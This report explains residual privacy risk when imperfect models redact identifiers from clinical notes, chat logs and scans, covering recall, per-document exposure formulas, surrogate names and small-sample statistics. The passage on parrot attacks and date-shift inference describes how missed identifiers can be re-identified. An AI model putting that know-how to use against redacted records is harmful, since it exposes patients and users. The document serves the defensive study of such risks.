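# Residual risk when an imperfect model performs the privacy or safety safeguard

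## Models used as privacy and safety safeguards

A safeguard model is a machine-learning model whose output decides what an organisation removes, releases or blocks. The protected system is the dataset, service or other model that the safeguard is meant to make safe. Hospitals use safeguard models to remove patients' names from medical notes, technology companies use them to clean stored conversations, and AI developers use them to stop dangerous requests before a chatbot answers. These organisations use models because there are too many notes and messages for people to read. Every safeguard model misses some cases, and residual risk is the chance and severity of the harm that remains after the safeguard has run.

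Researchers have worked on removing identifiers from clinical notes for about two decades. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philter, an externally audited program at the University of California, San Francisco, has removed identifiers from more than 130 million notes on 2.75 million patients. More than 600 researchers can use those notes without further ethics review. Philter uses hand-written rules. Newer tools supplement or replace such rules with trained models.

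Chat logs are a more recent case. When the New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a lawsuit, OpenAI said in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it was running a de-identification procedure on every affected chat. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and rate the chatbot's replies. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a prompt, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

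A request filter is a model that protects another model. It screens messages before they reach a chatbot, and when it misses a dangerous request, the chatbot answers it. Safety filtering and detecting personal details are similar enough that *GLiNER Guard* (2026) offers a single family of models for both.

### The basic terms

A miss, or false negative, is a case that the safeguard model should have caught and did not. Recall is the share of the cases needing removal that the model caught, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the model's detections that were correct. With TP for correct detections, FN for misses and FP for false alarms:

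- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose a batch of notes contains 200 identifiers and a model marks 220 passages, 190 of them correctly. It has missed 10 identifiers, so recall (R) is 95% and the miss rate is 5%. Precision (P) is 190/220, or about 86%. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), or about 90% here. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, which people who work on privacy seldom do. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), a de-identification system for clinical notes, treats a missed identifier as a disclosure, whereas a false alarm removes a clinical word.

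A direct identifier, such as a full name or telephone number, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an age, a job or a rare diagnosis, identifies someone only in combination with other details. Redaction means removing or masking identifiers in a text or image. De-identification is the wider task of processing records so that they no longer readily identify people. Anonymisation is stricter and requires that people no longer be identifiable under the applicable legal test. Even a redaction model that works perfectly can leave a record that fails this test, because someone can link the remaining details to a real person, which is called re-identification.

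High recall over identifiers also does not mean that most documents come out clean, since a single missed name can expose a whole document.

### Deletion, encryption and a model's guess

Deleting a conversation removes every identifier in it, including the ones nobody thought of. Encryption with a sound cipher hides the whole text, so it protects a rare surname as well as a common one. Both safeguards can fail if someone forgets a backup or steals a key, but an engineer can look for backups and guard keys without knowing what the text contains.

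A redaction model's errors depend on the text it is given. It may catch "Smith" and miss an unfamiliar surname in the same sentence. The model's design doesn't reveal how often this will happen, so someone has to run the model on a labelled sample and count the misses. The resulting miss rate applies only to that sample. *TIDE 2.0* reports a recall of 0.88 on notes from Stanford Medicine and 0.77 on notes from a different institution, though some of the gap may come from differences in how the two sets were labelled. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, cites a starker case in which a model trained on one collection of clinical notes caught 39% of the names in another collection, where dictionary-based tools caught 97%.

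Small changes in formatting can lower a safeguard model's recall. Hellemans and colleagues altered one feature of their test notes at a time. Replacing the names with other names made no significant difference, but changing how patients' names were formatted cut one model's recall by 19.2 percentage points on a synthetic test set. A hospital that adopts a new template for its notes could therefore raise its miss rate without changing the safeguard.

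Organisations accept this uncertainty because researchers can still read redacted text, whereas they can learn nothing from a deleted note, or from an encrypted one without the key. Encryption does not end the reliance on models. OpenAI plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that even the company cannot read them, but it would still use automated systems to look for serious misuse.

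### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a redaction model that anyone can download, with a model card that sets out its design, test results and limits. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) is an August reissue of the card with the same scores. OpenAI (2025) had already used the name Privacy Filter for an internal filter that masks personal details in training data.

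The released model has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, of which 50 million are active for any one piece of text. That is small enough for a laptop or a web browser, so unredacted text need not leave the machine. It covers eight categories:

- names of private people, including usernames
- private addresses
- private email addresses
- private phone numbers
- private web and IP addresses
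- dates that identify a private person, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to a service

The card includes the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes 33 scores for each token in a single pass. One score is for "background", meaning nothing to remove. The other 32 cover the eight categories, each with four possible positions: the beginning, inside or end of an identifier, or an identifier one token long. If each word is one token, "Ben" should score highest as the beginning of a name, "Morgan" as the end of one, and "lives" and "at" as background.

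Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce impossible sequences, such as the middle of an address with no beginning. A second component, a Viterbi decoder, therefore selects the permitted sequence of labels with the best total score. Neighbouring labels then join into spans, here a two-word name and a three-word address. Other software replaces each span with a placeholder or a false name, deletes it, or sends the passage to a human reviewer.

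In its announcement, OpenAI demonstrates the result on an invented work email. Masking removes both correspondents' names, the email address and the phone number, as well as a product launch date and a project file number. The last two do not fit the card's definitions very well, since a launch date does not obviously identify a private person. The demonstration therefore arguably includes some over-redaction, which is the removal of material that was not identifying and that a reader needed.

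The model only labels existing words, so it cannot add new ones. In a study of patient records at the University of Oxford, some generative language models inserted text that was not in the original, occasionally including fabricated medical details.

### The operating point

In a simple detector, each candidate span carries a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the software masks it. That choice is the operating point. Here is an invented home-visit note, under a policy of removing names and phone numbers:

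> 1. Visited Marta Lindqvist at home.
> 2. Parkinson's disease stable, continue tablets.
> 3. Daughter Bo collects the prescription, phone 0555 014 7732.
> 4. Hoehn and Yahr stage 3. Neighbour Rose has the spare key.
> 5. Patient was the only vet on the island until last spring.

Four details should go: Marta Lindqvist, Bo, Rose and the phone number. Suppose the model gives these scores: Marta Lindqvist 0.97, the phone number 0.93, Rose 0.60, Parkinson 0.45, Bo 0.30, Hoehn 0.27 and Yahr 0.24. (Hoehn and Yahr gave their names to a scale for the severity of Parkinson's disease.)

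| Threshold | What the software masks | Misses | Wrongly masked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Marta Lindqvist, phone number | 2 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.40 | the above, Rose, Parkinson | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.20 | the above, Bo, Hoehn, Yahr | 0 | 3 | 100% | 57% |

At the lowest threshold, the model removes every name, but it also removes the patient's illness. Line 5 remains at every setting because it mentions a job, an indirect identifier that the policy has no category for. Anyone from the island would recognize the patient from that line.

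Privacy Filter's decoder has six adjustable settings instead of a single threshold of this kind. They make it easier or harder for a sequence of labels to stay in background, start a span or continue one. Settings that favour starting and continuing spans mask more text and increase recall, while the opposite settings increase precision.

The same trade-off between recall and precision appears in real notes. Burkin built a toolkit that combines several detectors and tested it on nursing notes containing 889 identifiers. A configuration built for recall missed 10 of them, but its precision was about 54%, so nearly half of the passages it marked contained no identifier. A configuration without one of the detectors caught 96.5% of the identifiers with a precision of 83.2%.

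The precision an operator gives up for high recall depends heavily on the model. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that, on notes about children with cancer, DeepSeek V3.2 raised 2,264 false alarms at 98.3% recall, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 679 at comparable recall.

The text an operator uses to set the threshold also matters. Benchmarks tend to contain far more identifiers than ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore set each detector's threshold by its false-alarm rate on 100,000 real chatbot conversations before comparing recall.

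### Published scores and stated limits

OpenAI's headline result for Privacy Filter comes from PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. The model reached token-level recall of 98.0% and precision of 94.0%. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, recall was 98.1% and precision was 96.8%.

Those corrections mostly concern false alarms. Another OpenAI model reviewed the spans that Privacy Filter had marked but the benchmark had not, and classified about 10,000 of them as real identifiers. Human reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed every time. For spans that the benchmark had labelled but Privacy Filter had missed, agreement was only 85%, and OpenAI left those labels unchanged. The review did not cover identifiers that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed, so the recall figure may be somewhat too high.

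Recall was 96.5% and precision about 75% on passwords and keys in computer code. Recall fell to 79.5% and precision to 41.4% on SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions. Part of the drop comes from differing definitions, because SPY counts only details about the person asking the question.

OpenAI also wrote harder synthetic tests. Some vary the text that signals an identifier ("this is my home landline number"), and others disguise the identifier itself.

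| Synthetic test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clue just before the identifier | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Clue just after it | 70.5% | 86.9% |
| No clue | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Misleading description, such as "a painting title" | 68.7% | 72.8% |
| Unusual spacing | 63.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits written as words | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Spelling alphabet ("charlie oscar") | 69.4% | 27.3% |
| Line breaks inside the identifier | 81.2% | 45.3% |
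| "At" and "dot" written out | 97.6% | 56.1% |

Recall varies widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Recall for phone numbers was 91.9% when a clue came before the number and 31.8% when there was none. For addresses, it was only 41.4% even with a clue. People do type bare phone numbers into chat windows, so these misses can occur in ordinary use.

In one test, recall also dropped as the gap grew between a clue and the private information it identified. For example, a user announces that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. OpenAI suspects that the training data held too few such examples. The model's design probably contributes. The model accepts 128,000 tokens at once, but its layers connect a token only to the 128 on either side. If all eight layers work this way, a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away cannot affect the label.

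In the benchmark's six languages, recall ran from 93.7% for Dutch to 96.9% for French. On new synthetic text in 13 other languages, it ran from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese. The tests with a clue in front show a wider gap: 95.6% in English against 71.5% to 82.1% in 11 other languages. (The card elsewhere gives 86.3% for what appear to be the same English examples, without explaining the difference, so the comparison between languages is safer than the absolute figures.)

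OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as one layer among several and warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymisation, legal compliance or safety. It lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the likely misses, so people whose names are rare in the training data face more of the risk. Users can change what counts as private only by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). OpenAI advises keeping human reviewers for medical, legal and other sensitive work.

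Outside tests suggest that users should take these warnings literally. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks and counted a detection as correct only when its boundaries matched exactly, which is stricter than scoring individual tokens. Recall was 81.8% on the medical part of SPY and 49.0% on English financial documents. Scores for names in Ukrainian and Persian were close to zero. These may exaggerate the weakness, because the test text was encyclopaedic and many of the names belonged to public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. But English scored far higher on the same kind of text, so the weakness in other scripts seems real.

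All such comparisons depend on how the benchmark defines what a model should catch, and a different definition can raise or lower a model's recall by many points. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a benchmark from the same publisher as PII-Masking-300k, requiring some sign in the text of what each number was. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were labelled only in the original version.

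Hellemans and colleagues ran OpenAI's detector on 300 real Dutch hospital notes, and it caught 72.1% of the identifying characters, compared with 93.7% recall on the benchmark's synthetic Dutch text. On notes from a general practice, it also removed 11.46% of the text that was not identifying. A much smaller model that they had trained on the hospital's own notes caught 98.9% of the identifying characters in the hospital notes and removed 0.24% of the other text. This supports OpenAI's advice to test and fine-tune on local data, but the hospital-trained model's recall fell to 87.0% on the general-practice notes.

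## From missed identifiers to exposed documents and people

Recall is measured per identifier, but organisations release whole documents, and the harm falls on the people described in them. If every clinical note contains 16 identifiers, a redaction model with 99.5% recall leaves at least one identifier in about one note in 13.

### The chance that a document keeps an identifier

Let r be the model's recall and k the number of identifiers in a document. The model catches any one identifier with probability r. If each catch is independent of the others, it catches two with probability r × r, and all k with probability r^k. Every other outcome leaves something behind:

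chance that a document keeps at least one identifier = 1 − r^k

If a model has 99.5% recall and misses each identifier independently, a note with 16 identifiers has about a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.995^16) of keeping at least one. In a million such notes, about 77,000 would still contain an identifier. Getting that below 1% of notes would take recall of about 99.94%.

| Recall | 5 identifiers | 16 identifiers | 40 identifiers |
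|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.6% | 56.0% | 87.1% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 14.9% | 33.1% |
| 99.5% | 2.5% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

The columns cover a realistic range. Hellemans and colleagues marked about 14 identifiers per note in their Dutch hospital set and about 40 in their general-practice set. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) found that three de-identification models also became less accurate as clinical texts got longer, with F1 scores falling by 5% to 25%.

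The formula assumes that every identifier is equally easy to catch, that missing one does not change the chance of missing another, and that all documents contain the same number of identifiers. None of these assumptions is exactly true. A model that misses an unusual surname will often miss it again further down the page, so some documents have several misses and others have none.

The share of notes exposed depends on how much the misses bunch together. If a model with 99.5% recall either cleans a note completely or misses everything in it, only 0.5% of notes keep an identifier. If no two misses fall in the same note, the share is k(1 − r), or 8%. Independence gives 7.7%, which is close to the worst case, so the independence formula is a sensible planning figure for someone who knows only the recall. Bunching exposes fewer notes, but each exposed note keeps more identifiers on average.

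Most patients also have more than one note. The University of California archive that Philter cleaned averages about 47 notes per patient. If each note independently had a 7.7% chance of keeping an identifier, about 98% of patients with 47 notes would have at least one exposed note. The real archive seems to be far cleaner. Hellemans and colleagues report that its external auditors found no leftover identifiers in the 17 non-date categories listed in US health-privacy rules.

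### A test on Greek discharge notes

*Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check the formula. The program it describes, also called Morpheus, de-identifies Greek hospital notes on an ordinary laptop, using rules, word lists and neural name detectors. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 500 discharge notes about fictional patients, in the layouts of real Greek hospitals, and two clinicians corrected the labels on every note. An identifier counted as removed only if no part of it survived.

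Morpheus removed 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers, a recall of 96.59%. With an average of 15.9 identifiers per note, the formula predicts that about 42% of the notes would keep at least one. The actual number was 210 notes, or 42.0%.

The match is partly luck. Morpheus caught every date of birth but only 72.9% of hospital names, and using a separate recall for each category raises the prediction to about 45%. The misses were also not independent. The 72 missed identifiers that concerned patients were in 52 notes, but if they had been scattered at random, they would have been in about 67. Those that concerned hospitals were spread more evenly than if they had been scattered at random, because most came from the letterhead and each note has only one. These effects roughly cancelled out here, but they may not in another collection.

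The 42% also says little about how bad the leftovers were:

| What the note still contained | Notes | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Any leftover identifier | 210 | 42.0% |
| Something identifying a hospital | 180 | 36.0% |
| Something linked to the patient | 52 | 10.4% |
| A complete patient-linked value | 3 | 0.6% |

Some notes appear in several rows. Of the 72 patient-linked items left in the notes, 55 were partial dates, typically a month and year in the medical history. Another 14 were parts of home addresses, three of which included the house number. The other three were complete values, two of them relatives' telephone numbers and one a surname, the feminine form of the patient's family name. No patient's own full name, telephone number, date of birth, hospital number or social security number remained.

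Counting only exposed documents gives a 42% failure rate, while counting only the patients' own complete identifiers gives zero. The three-note figure seems the most useful for judging direct exposure, but the hospital names still matter because a reader who knows the hospital has far fewer people to consider when trying to identify a patient with a rare disease.

Morpheus also has a separate scan that checks the outgoing text. It flagged both telephone numbers and none of the other 269 leftovers. The scan looks for identifiers with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers and postcodes. Only seven leftovers were of a kind it looks for, and it missed five of those because of gaps in its rules.

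Results may well be worse on real notes, because synthetic text tends to be easier than what clinicians type and the developers ran this evaluation themselves.

### From an exposed document to an identified person

A leftover identifier does harm only if it points to someone and somebody makes use of it. A rough accounting therefore multiplies four quantities:

expected identifications = documents × chance of a residual × share of residuals that identify someone × chance that someone with access uses one

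In a million notes like the Greek ones, about 420,000 would still contain some identifying text. Three in 210 of those, or 6,000 notes, would contain a complete patient-linked value. If vetted researchers used the notes inside a locked-down system, and the chance of someone noticing and exploiting any given one of the 6,000 were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of identifications would be 0.6. If the hospital put the same notes on the internet and the chance rose to 1 in 100, the expected number would be 60. Both chances of exploitation are invented, and this probability is the hardest of the four to measure. The 6,000 is also uncertain, since a share based on three notes could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

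In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) set out a similar chain, building on earlier work by Scaiano and colleagues. They consider British secure data environments, where approved researchers analyse records on the custodian's own computers. They multiply the chance that the software leaks an identifier, the chance that an attacker recognises the leak among realistic fake identifiers, and the chance that the attacker gets access. They take the best recall as 0.97 to 0.99 and the other two chances as near zero, and conclude that the overall risk is close to zero.

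Their case on access is fairly convincing. Researchers need training, an approved project and a trusted employer, and they cannot bring in outside data without permission. But the calculation has some gaps:

- One minus recall is the chance of missing a single identifier. The chance for a whole note is several times larger, as the formula shows.
- Someone who already works inside the environment has access, so for a curious insider that term is one.
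- The chance of recognising a leak is probably well above zero, as later tests of fake identifiers suggest.

The argument also doesn't carry over to weaker settings, such as contractors reading chatbot prompts.

The terms in such a chain can also depend on each other. Ford and colleagues point out that a leaked "James" would hardly identify anyone in Britain, because the name is so common. A rare surname might identify a single family, and a model is also more likely to miss it. Anyone using the chain should therefore measure the identifying share among the identifiers the model missed, because the share among identifiers in general would probably be too low.

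There is little evidence about how often leaks lead to harm. Ford and colleagues cite an American study of breaches involving more than 90 million health records between 2019 and 2021. It found no case of a patient being re-identified or harmed. That is somewhat reassuring, but victims of fraud or gossip can rarely trace it to a particular leak, so such harm could easily go unrecorded.

### Where the misses come from

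Some misses have trivial causes. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 online tutoring sessions that the provider had already cleaned with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction toolkit, and some rules of its own. A language model reviewed the 115,620 messages, while researchers checked a sample of its work and refined its instructions. It found 201 messages that still contained an identifier, 159 of which involved names. In examples the researchers wrote to illustrate the pattern, Presidio catches the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not in "Hi Alex" without the comma.

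Students often type this way. The count of 201 messages may also be too low, since the reviewing model could have missed names as well. The researchers turned the corrected transcripts into a benchmark, MathEd-PII, on which even the stronger language models missed about a quarter of the identifiers. Gemini 3 Pro, with instructions that marked which messages were mathematical, caught 81.5% of identifiers in ordinary conversation and 61.8% in math-heavy passages.

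Redacting scanned pages adds steps that can fail. A typical system uses optical character recognition to turn the image into text, finds identifiers in the text, then draws boxes over them on the image. In *LeakageBench*, Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026) tested 14 configurations on 500 pages of invoices, letters, emails and forms. They counted names, contact details and reference numbers, such as policy or case numbers, as critical identifiers. Every configuration left at least one of these exposed on at least 96.8% of the pages that had any.

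This figure probably overstates how much a reader could see. The benchmark counts an identifier as protected only if the system labels its type correctly and draws a tight box around it. The overlap between the predicted and correct boxes must be at least 75% of their combined area, so a box that covers a name completely but is 50% larger than the correct box scores 67% and counts as a leak. Ignoring the type labels makes little difference, since the lowest leakage is still 94.5% of pages. The tightness rule matters much more. With type labels ignored, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using a tool for cropping and zooming, left 2,549 critical identifiers exposed by this measure, but it had drawn an overlapping box on about 99% of them. Some of those boxes would have hidden the whole name and others only half of it, and the published scores don't distinguish these cases.

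The recognition errors are harder to dismiss. Amazon's Textract, the better of the two recognition programs the researchers compared, failed to recover 14.6% of the critical values, which a person may still be able to read on the page. With 8.6 critical identifiers per page, the document formula implies that about 74% of pages would keep at least one even if the detector were perfect. The true share would be lower because unreadable text tends to cluster on bad scans.

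Moving a model to another department can also change its results. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford study in which some models invented text, compared nine models on 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.949 on general pathology reports, which follow a template, but 0.672 on X-ray reports about bones and joints, which are free-form and often mention fractures named after doctors. Microsoft's commercial service did best overall, with recall of 95.0%.

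Local training can improve a model's recall for one type of identifier while reducing it for another. AnonCAT, a trainable de-identification program, initially caught only 23.6% of telephone numbers in the Oxford records because it did not recognize the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. After adaptation and training on 365 local examples, it caught 98.7%. But its recall for names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of the old. A hospital that tested only telephone numbers would have missed this drop.

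More varied training data may help a model work in new settings. Hellemans and colleagues trained a second model only on synthetic Dutch notes in deliberately varied formats. On real hospital notes, it caught 96.1% of the identifying text, less than the model trained on the hospital's own notes. On general-practice notes, it caught 90.3%, compared with 87.0% for the hospital-trained model. Every system they tested did worse in general practice than in the hospital, and a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 84.2% to 60.8%.

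Manual redaction also leaves a residual risk, because people miss identifiers too. In the Oxford study, every disagreement between the clinicians who labelled the records arose because one of them had overlooked an identifier. Hellemans and colleagues' two annotators caught 98.8% and 98.5% of the identifying text in the hospital notes, slightly less than the hospital-trained model. The annotators had helped to write the answer key, so this doesn't establish whether they or the model are better.

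### Who bears the misses

Average recall can hide large differences in how well a model protects different people. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, disease, bacterium or mineral. They put the names into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing, such as a report of finding "traces of Adomite", a surname that looks like the name of a mineral, at a work site.

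OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised 98.1% of popular American first names in these passages and 57% of the ambiguous names. It recognised only 10% of names resembling minerals. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from 99.6% to 78%, and a commercial privacy product from 99.5% to 63%. GPT-4o also recognised at least 40% of the ambiguous names in one passage but not in another.

Suppose one person in 20 had an ambiguous name like these and GPT-4o performed at the same rates. Its overall recall would be about 96%, but those people would account for more than half of the missed names. For someone mentioned four times in a document, the formula gives about a 7% chance of exposure if the name is popular and 89% if it is ambiguous.

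Ordinary documents would probably show a smaller gap, because Pham and colleagues wrote the passages to be confusing. In a related survey, 22 people recognised only about half of the difficult names as people's names. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. The name-swapping test by Hellemans and colleagues also suggests that detection does not have to depend on the particular name. Still, the concern is consistent with OpenAI's own warning about uncommon names.

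Test sets often can't reveal such gaps. All the fictional patients in the Morpheus study were adults, and all but one had a name in Greek script, so its near-perfect recall on patients' names is almost no evidence of how well it would do on children's names or on foreigners' names in Latin letters. In the Oxford records, 6,870 of the 6,901 names belonged to healthcare staff and only 31 to patients, so a model could miss every patient's name and still have recall above 99% for names.

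Hospitals can partly remedy this by giving the software the patient's name from the medical record. Ford and colleagues describe a London mental-health trust that does this and reports 98% recall and precision, and an Australian system that removed every patient name in its test. Hellemans and colleagues found that known names from the record raised the recall of a rule-based Dutch program from 78.5% to 88.0%. Their hospital-trained model barely improved because it was already catching most of the names. However, the record may not list a neighbour or a daughter's employer, and a company removing identifiers from chatbot conversations usually has no such record for the people its users write about.

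### Hiding misses among fakes

Most redaction software replaces each identifier it finds with a label such as NAME, so any real name it missed stands out on the page. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* notes that a larger collection is more certain to contain missed names, and that a malicious reader only has to look for them.

Another method replaces detected identifiers with realistic fakes, so that a missed name looks fake too. Researchers call this hiding in plain sight, and Carrell and colleagues published an early test of it on clinical text in 2013. The method does not improve recall, but it lowers the chance that a reader recognises and uses the identifiers that remain.

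When a model replaces real names with fake ones, it usually gives each person one fake name throughout a document. Suppose a note mentions Marta Lindqvist six times and the model misses one mention. The released note has five mentions of Karin Holm and one of Marta Lindqvist, and a careful reader can guess which name is real.

In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this clue. At each new mention, their program either repeats the previous fake name or draws a new one, with equal probability. The names in a note might then be Karin, Karin, Marta, Eva, Sofia, Sofia, and the real name appears no more often than the fakes. They simulated random misses in real clinical notes, counting a document as leaking only if the missed identifiers outnumbered the most repeated fake. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the new method reduced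 the share of leaking documents from 27.1% with consistent fakes to 0.1%. At a higher miss rate, it reduced the share from 94.2% to 57.7%.

Osborne and colleagues also cite a test by Simancek and Vydiswaran on 400 discharge summaries. Average name leakage was 13.1% when every mention got a new random name and 3.8% with the half-and-half method. The altered text is harder to read because one patient now appears under several names. Modern language models extracted medical information from it about as well as before, but some older tools made more mistakes about who had a condition.

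Both results depend on an attacker who does little more than count names. Someone who already suspects that Marta Lindqvist is in the data can search for her name and find it despite the fakes around it. The job, village and illness in the same note could then show whether the match is a coincidence.

A more sophisticated attack, called a parrot attack, imitates the original redaction model. The attacker labels all the names in the released text, real and fake, and trains a detector on them. Nearly all of those names are fakes that replaced names the original model detected, so the copy learns to detect names in the same places. The attacker then looks for names that a person can see but the copy misses, which are good candidates for the real names that the original model missed.

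In Osborne and colleagues' summary of such attacks, the fakes hid about 70% of leftover identifiers from human readers, but an attack using machine learning could expose about two-thirds of them. These results seem inconsistent with the near-zero chance of recognition that Ford and colleagues assume, based on two studies in which even clinicians could hardly pick out the real identifiers in their own altered records. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022), in *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, also reported minimal risk after testing Scottish records. The studies may differ because they set readers different tasks. A cautious estimate would use the results in which attackers did better. On those results, consistent fakes cut the risk by a factor of about three against a human reader and only 1.5 against a parrot attack, which is useful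 but far from eliminating it. Osborne and colleagues have not yet tested their own method against a parrot attack.

Dates need different treatment, because researchers want to know how long a patient stayed or how soon a complication followed. Software such as Hellemans and colleagues' MedDeID toolkit shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. This preserves the intervals, but it also preserves other patterns. In their study, 91.4% of the hospital notes were dated Monday to Friday, so an attacker could rule out any shift that put too many notes on weekends. They recommend shifts of more than a year in either direction, and they don't regard shifted dates as anonymous.

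### What over-redaction costs

A program could reach 100% recall by deleting every word, so a recall figure means little without a measure of what else the program removed. Rorris and colleagues checked 6,747 pieces of clinical information that Morpheus should have left alone, and it altered 190 of them, or 2.8%. Three-quarters of the altered items were drug names or eponyms (medical terms named after people). Morpheus altered about one eponym in five but only one diagnosis in 993.

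Fake identifiers make this kind of error difficult to notice. When Morpheus mistakes a drug for a person, it inserts an invented name of a person, place or street instead of leaving a gap, so the reader can't tell that a drug was ever there. It never swaps one drug for another, because its lists of fakes contain no medical terms. The original record stays intact, so the loss affects research and not the patient's treatment.

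Aghakasiri and colleagues had a computer scientist and a physician examine 500 wrongly redacted items per model to find out how much the lost words mattered. Physicians then judged whether each clinically relevant loss had a high or low impact.

| Text | Model | Clinically relevant, of 500 | High impact, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology referral letters | Deidentify (modified) | 22 | 15 |
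| | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 |

Llama 3.3, a general-purpose language model from Meta, made far fewer false alarms on the referral letters than the others, although it looks worst there. It wrongly removed 2,404 words, compared with 18,485 for the modified Deidentify. If the samples are representative, Llama caused roughly 320 high-impact losses in the 204 letters and Deidentify about 550. For the discharge summaries, the same calculation suggests that Llama caused about ten high-impact losses per document. At that rate, a researcher studying treatments or symptoms could reach wrong conclusions from text that looks properly cleaned.

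Small general-purpose models can remove an especially large amount of harmless text. In the Oxford comparison, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini caught 90.4% of identifying words when given ten examples, but about seven in ten of the words it removed were harmless. Kuo and colleagues found that these harmless words included diagnoses and symptoms.

In the tutoring transcripts, the provider's software had often removed mathematics. Zhou and colleagues judged that 64.9% of the messages it had redacted contained a wrong redaction. For instance, it mistook the digits after a decimal point for a driving licence number and removed part of the answer to a student's long division. Over 99% of its driving licence detections were false.

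Much of this loss did not improve privacy. On the MathEd-PII benchmark, a standard Presidio setup had recall of 74.7% and precision of 25.4%. When Gemini 3 Pro was told which messages were mathematical, it had recall of 76.4% and precision of 88.8%, and it cut false alarms about dates from 3,386 to 16.

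## Estimating a very small miss rate from a test sample

If each note contains 16 identifiers, a model can miss only about one identifier in 1,600 if it is to remove every identifier from 99% of notes. A model with that miss rate has a 73% chance of catching every identifier in a test set of 500. A model that misses three times as many still has a 39% chance of doing so, so a perfect score does little to distinguish the two.

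### A test with no misses

Let p be the model's true miss rate and n the number of test cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

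Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

A claim that a model misses fewer than 1 identifier in 10,000 therefore needs a test on about 30,000 identifiers with no misses. Tests of AI safety measures are usually much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest set of prompts it reviews has 2,100, enough to lower that limit to 1 in 701. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts.

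The 95% means that a model whose miss rate is above the limit would pass with no misses less than 5% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to detectors of AI-written text, points out that the 95% is not the probability that the true miss rate is below the limit. The formula fails if testers look at the results before deciding when to stop. For example, a model with a miss rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of no misses in a batch of 1,000 cases. A developer who tries 20 batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one with no misses to publish.

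Requiring zero misses can also fail good models. A model that misses 1 identifier in 20,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of having no misses in 30,000 cases. A larger test that allows a few misses would pass it more often.

### A test with a few misses

If the test finds k misses, the upper limit is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time. In symbols, it is the p that solves:

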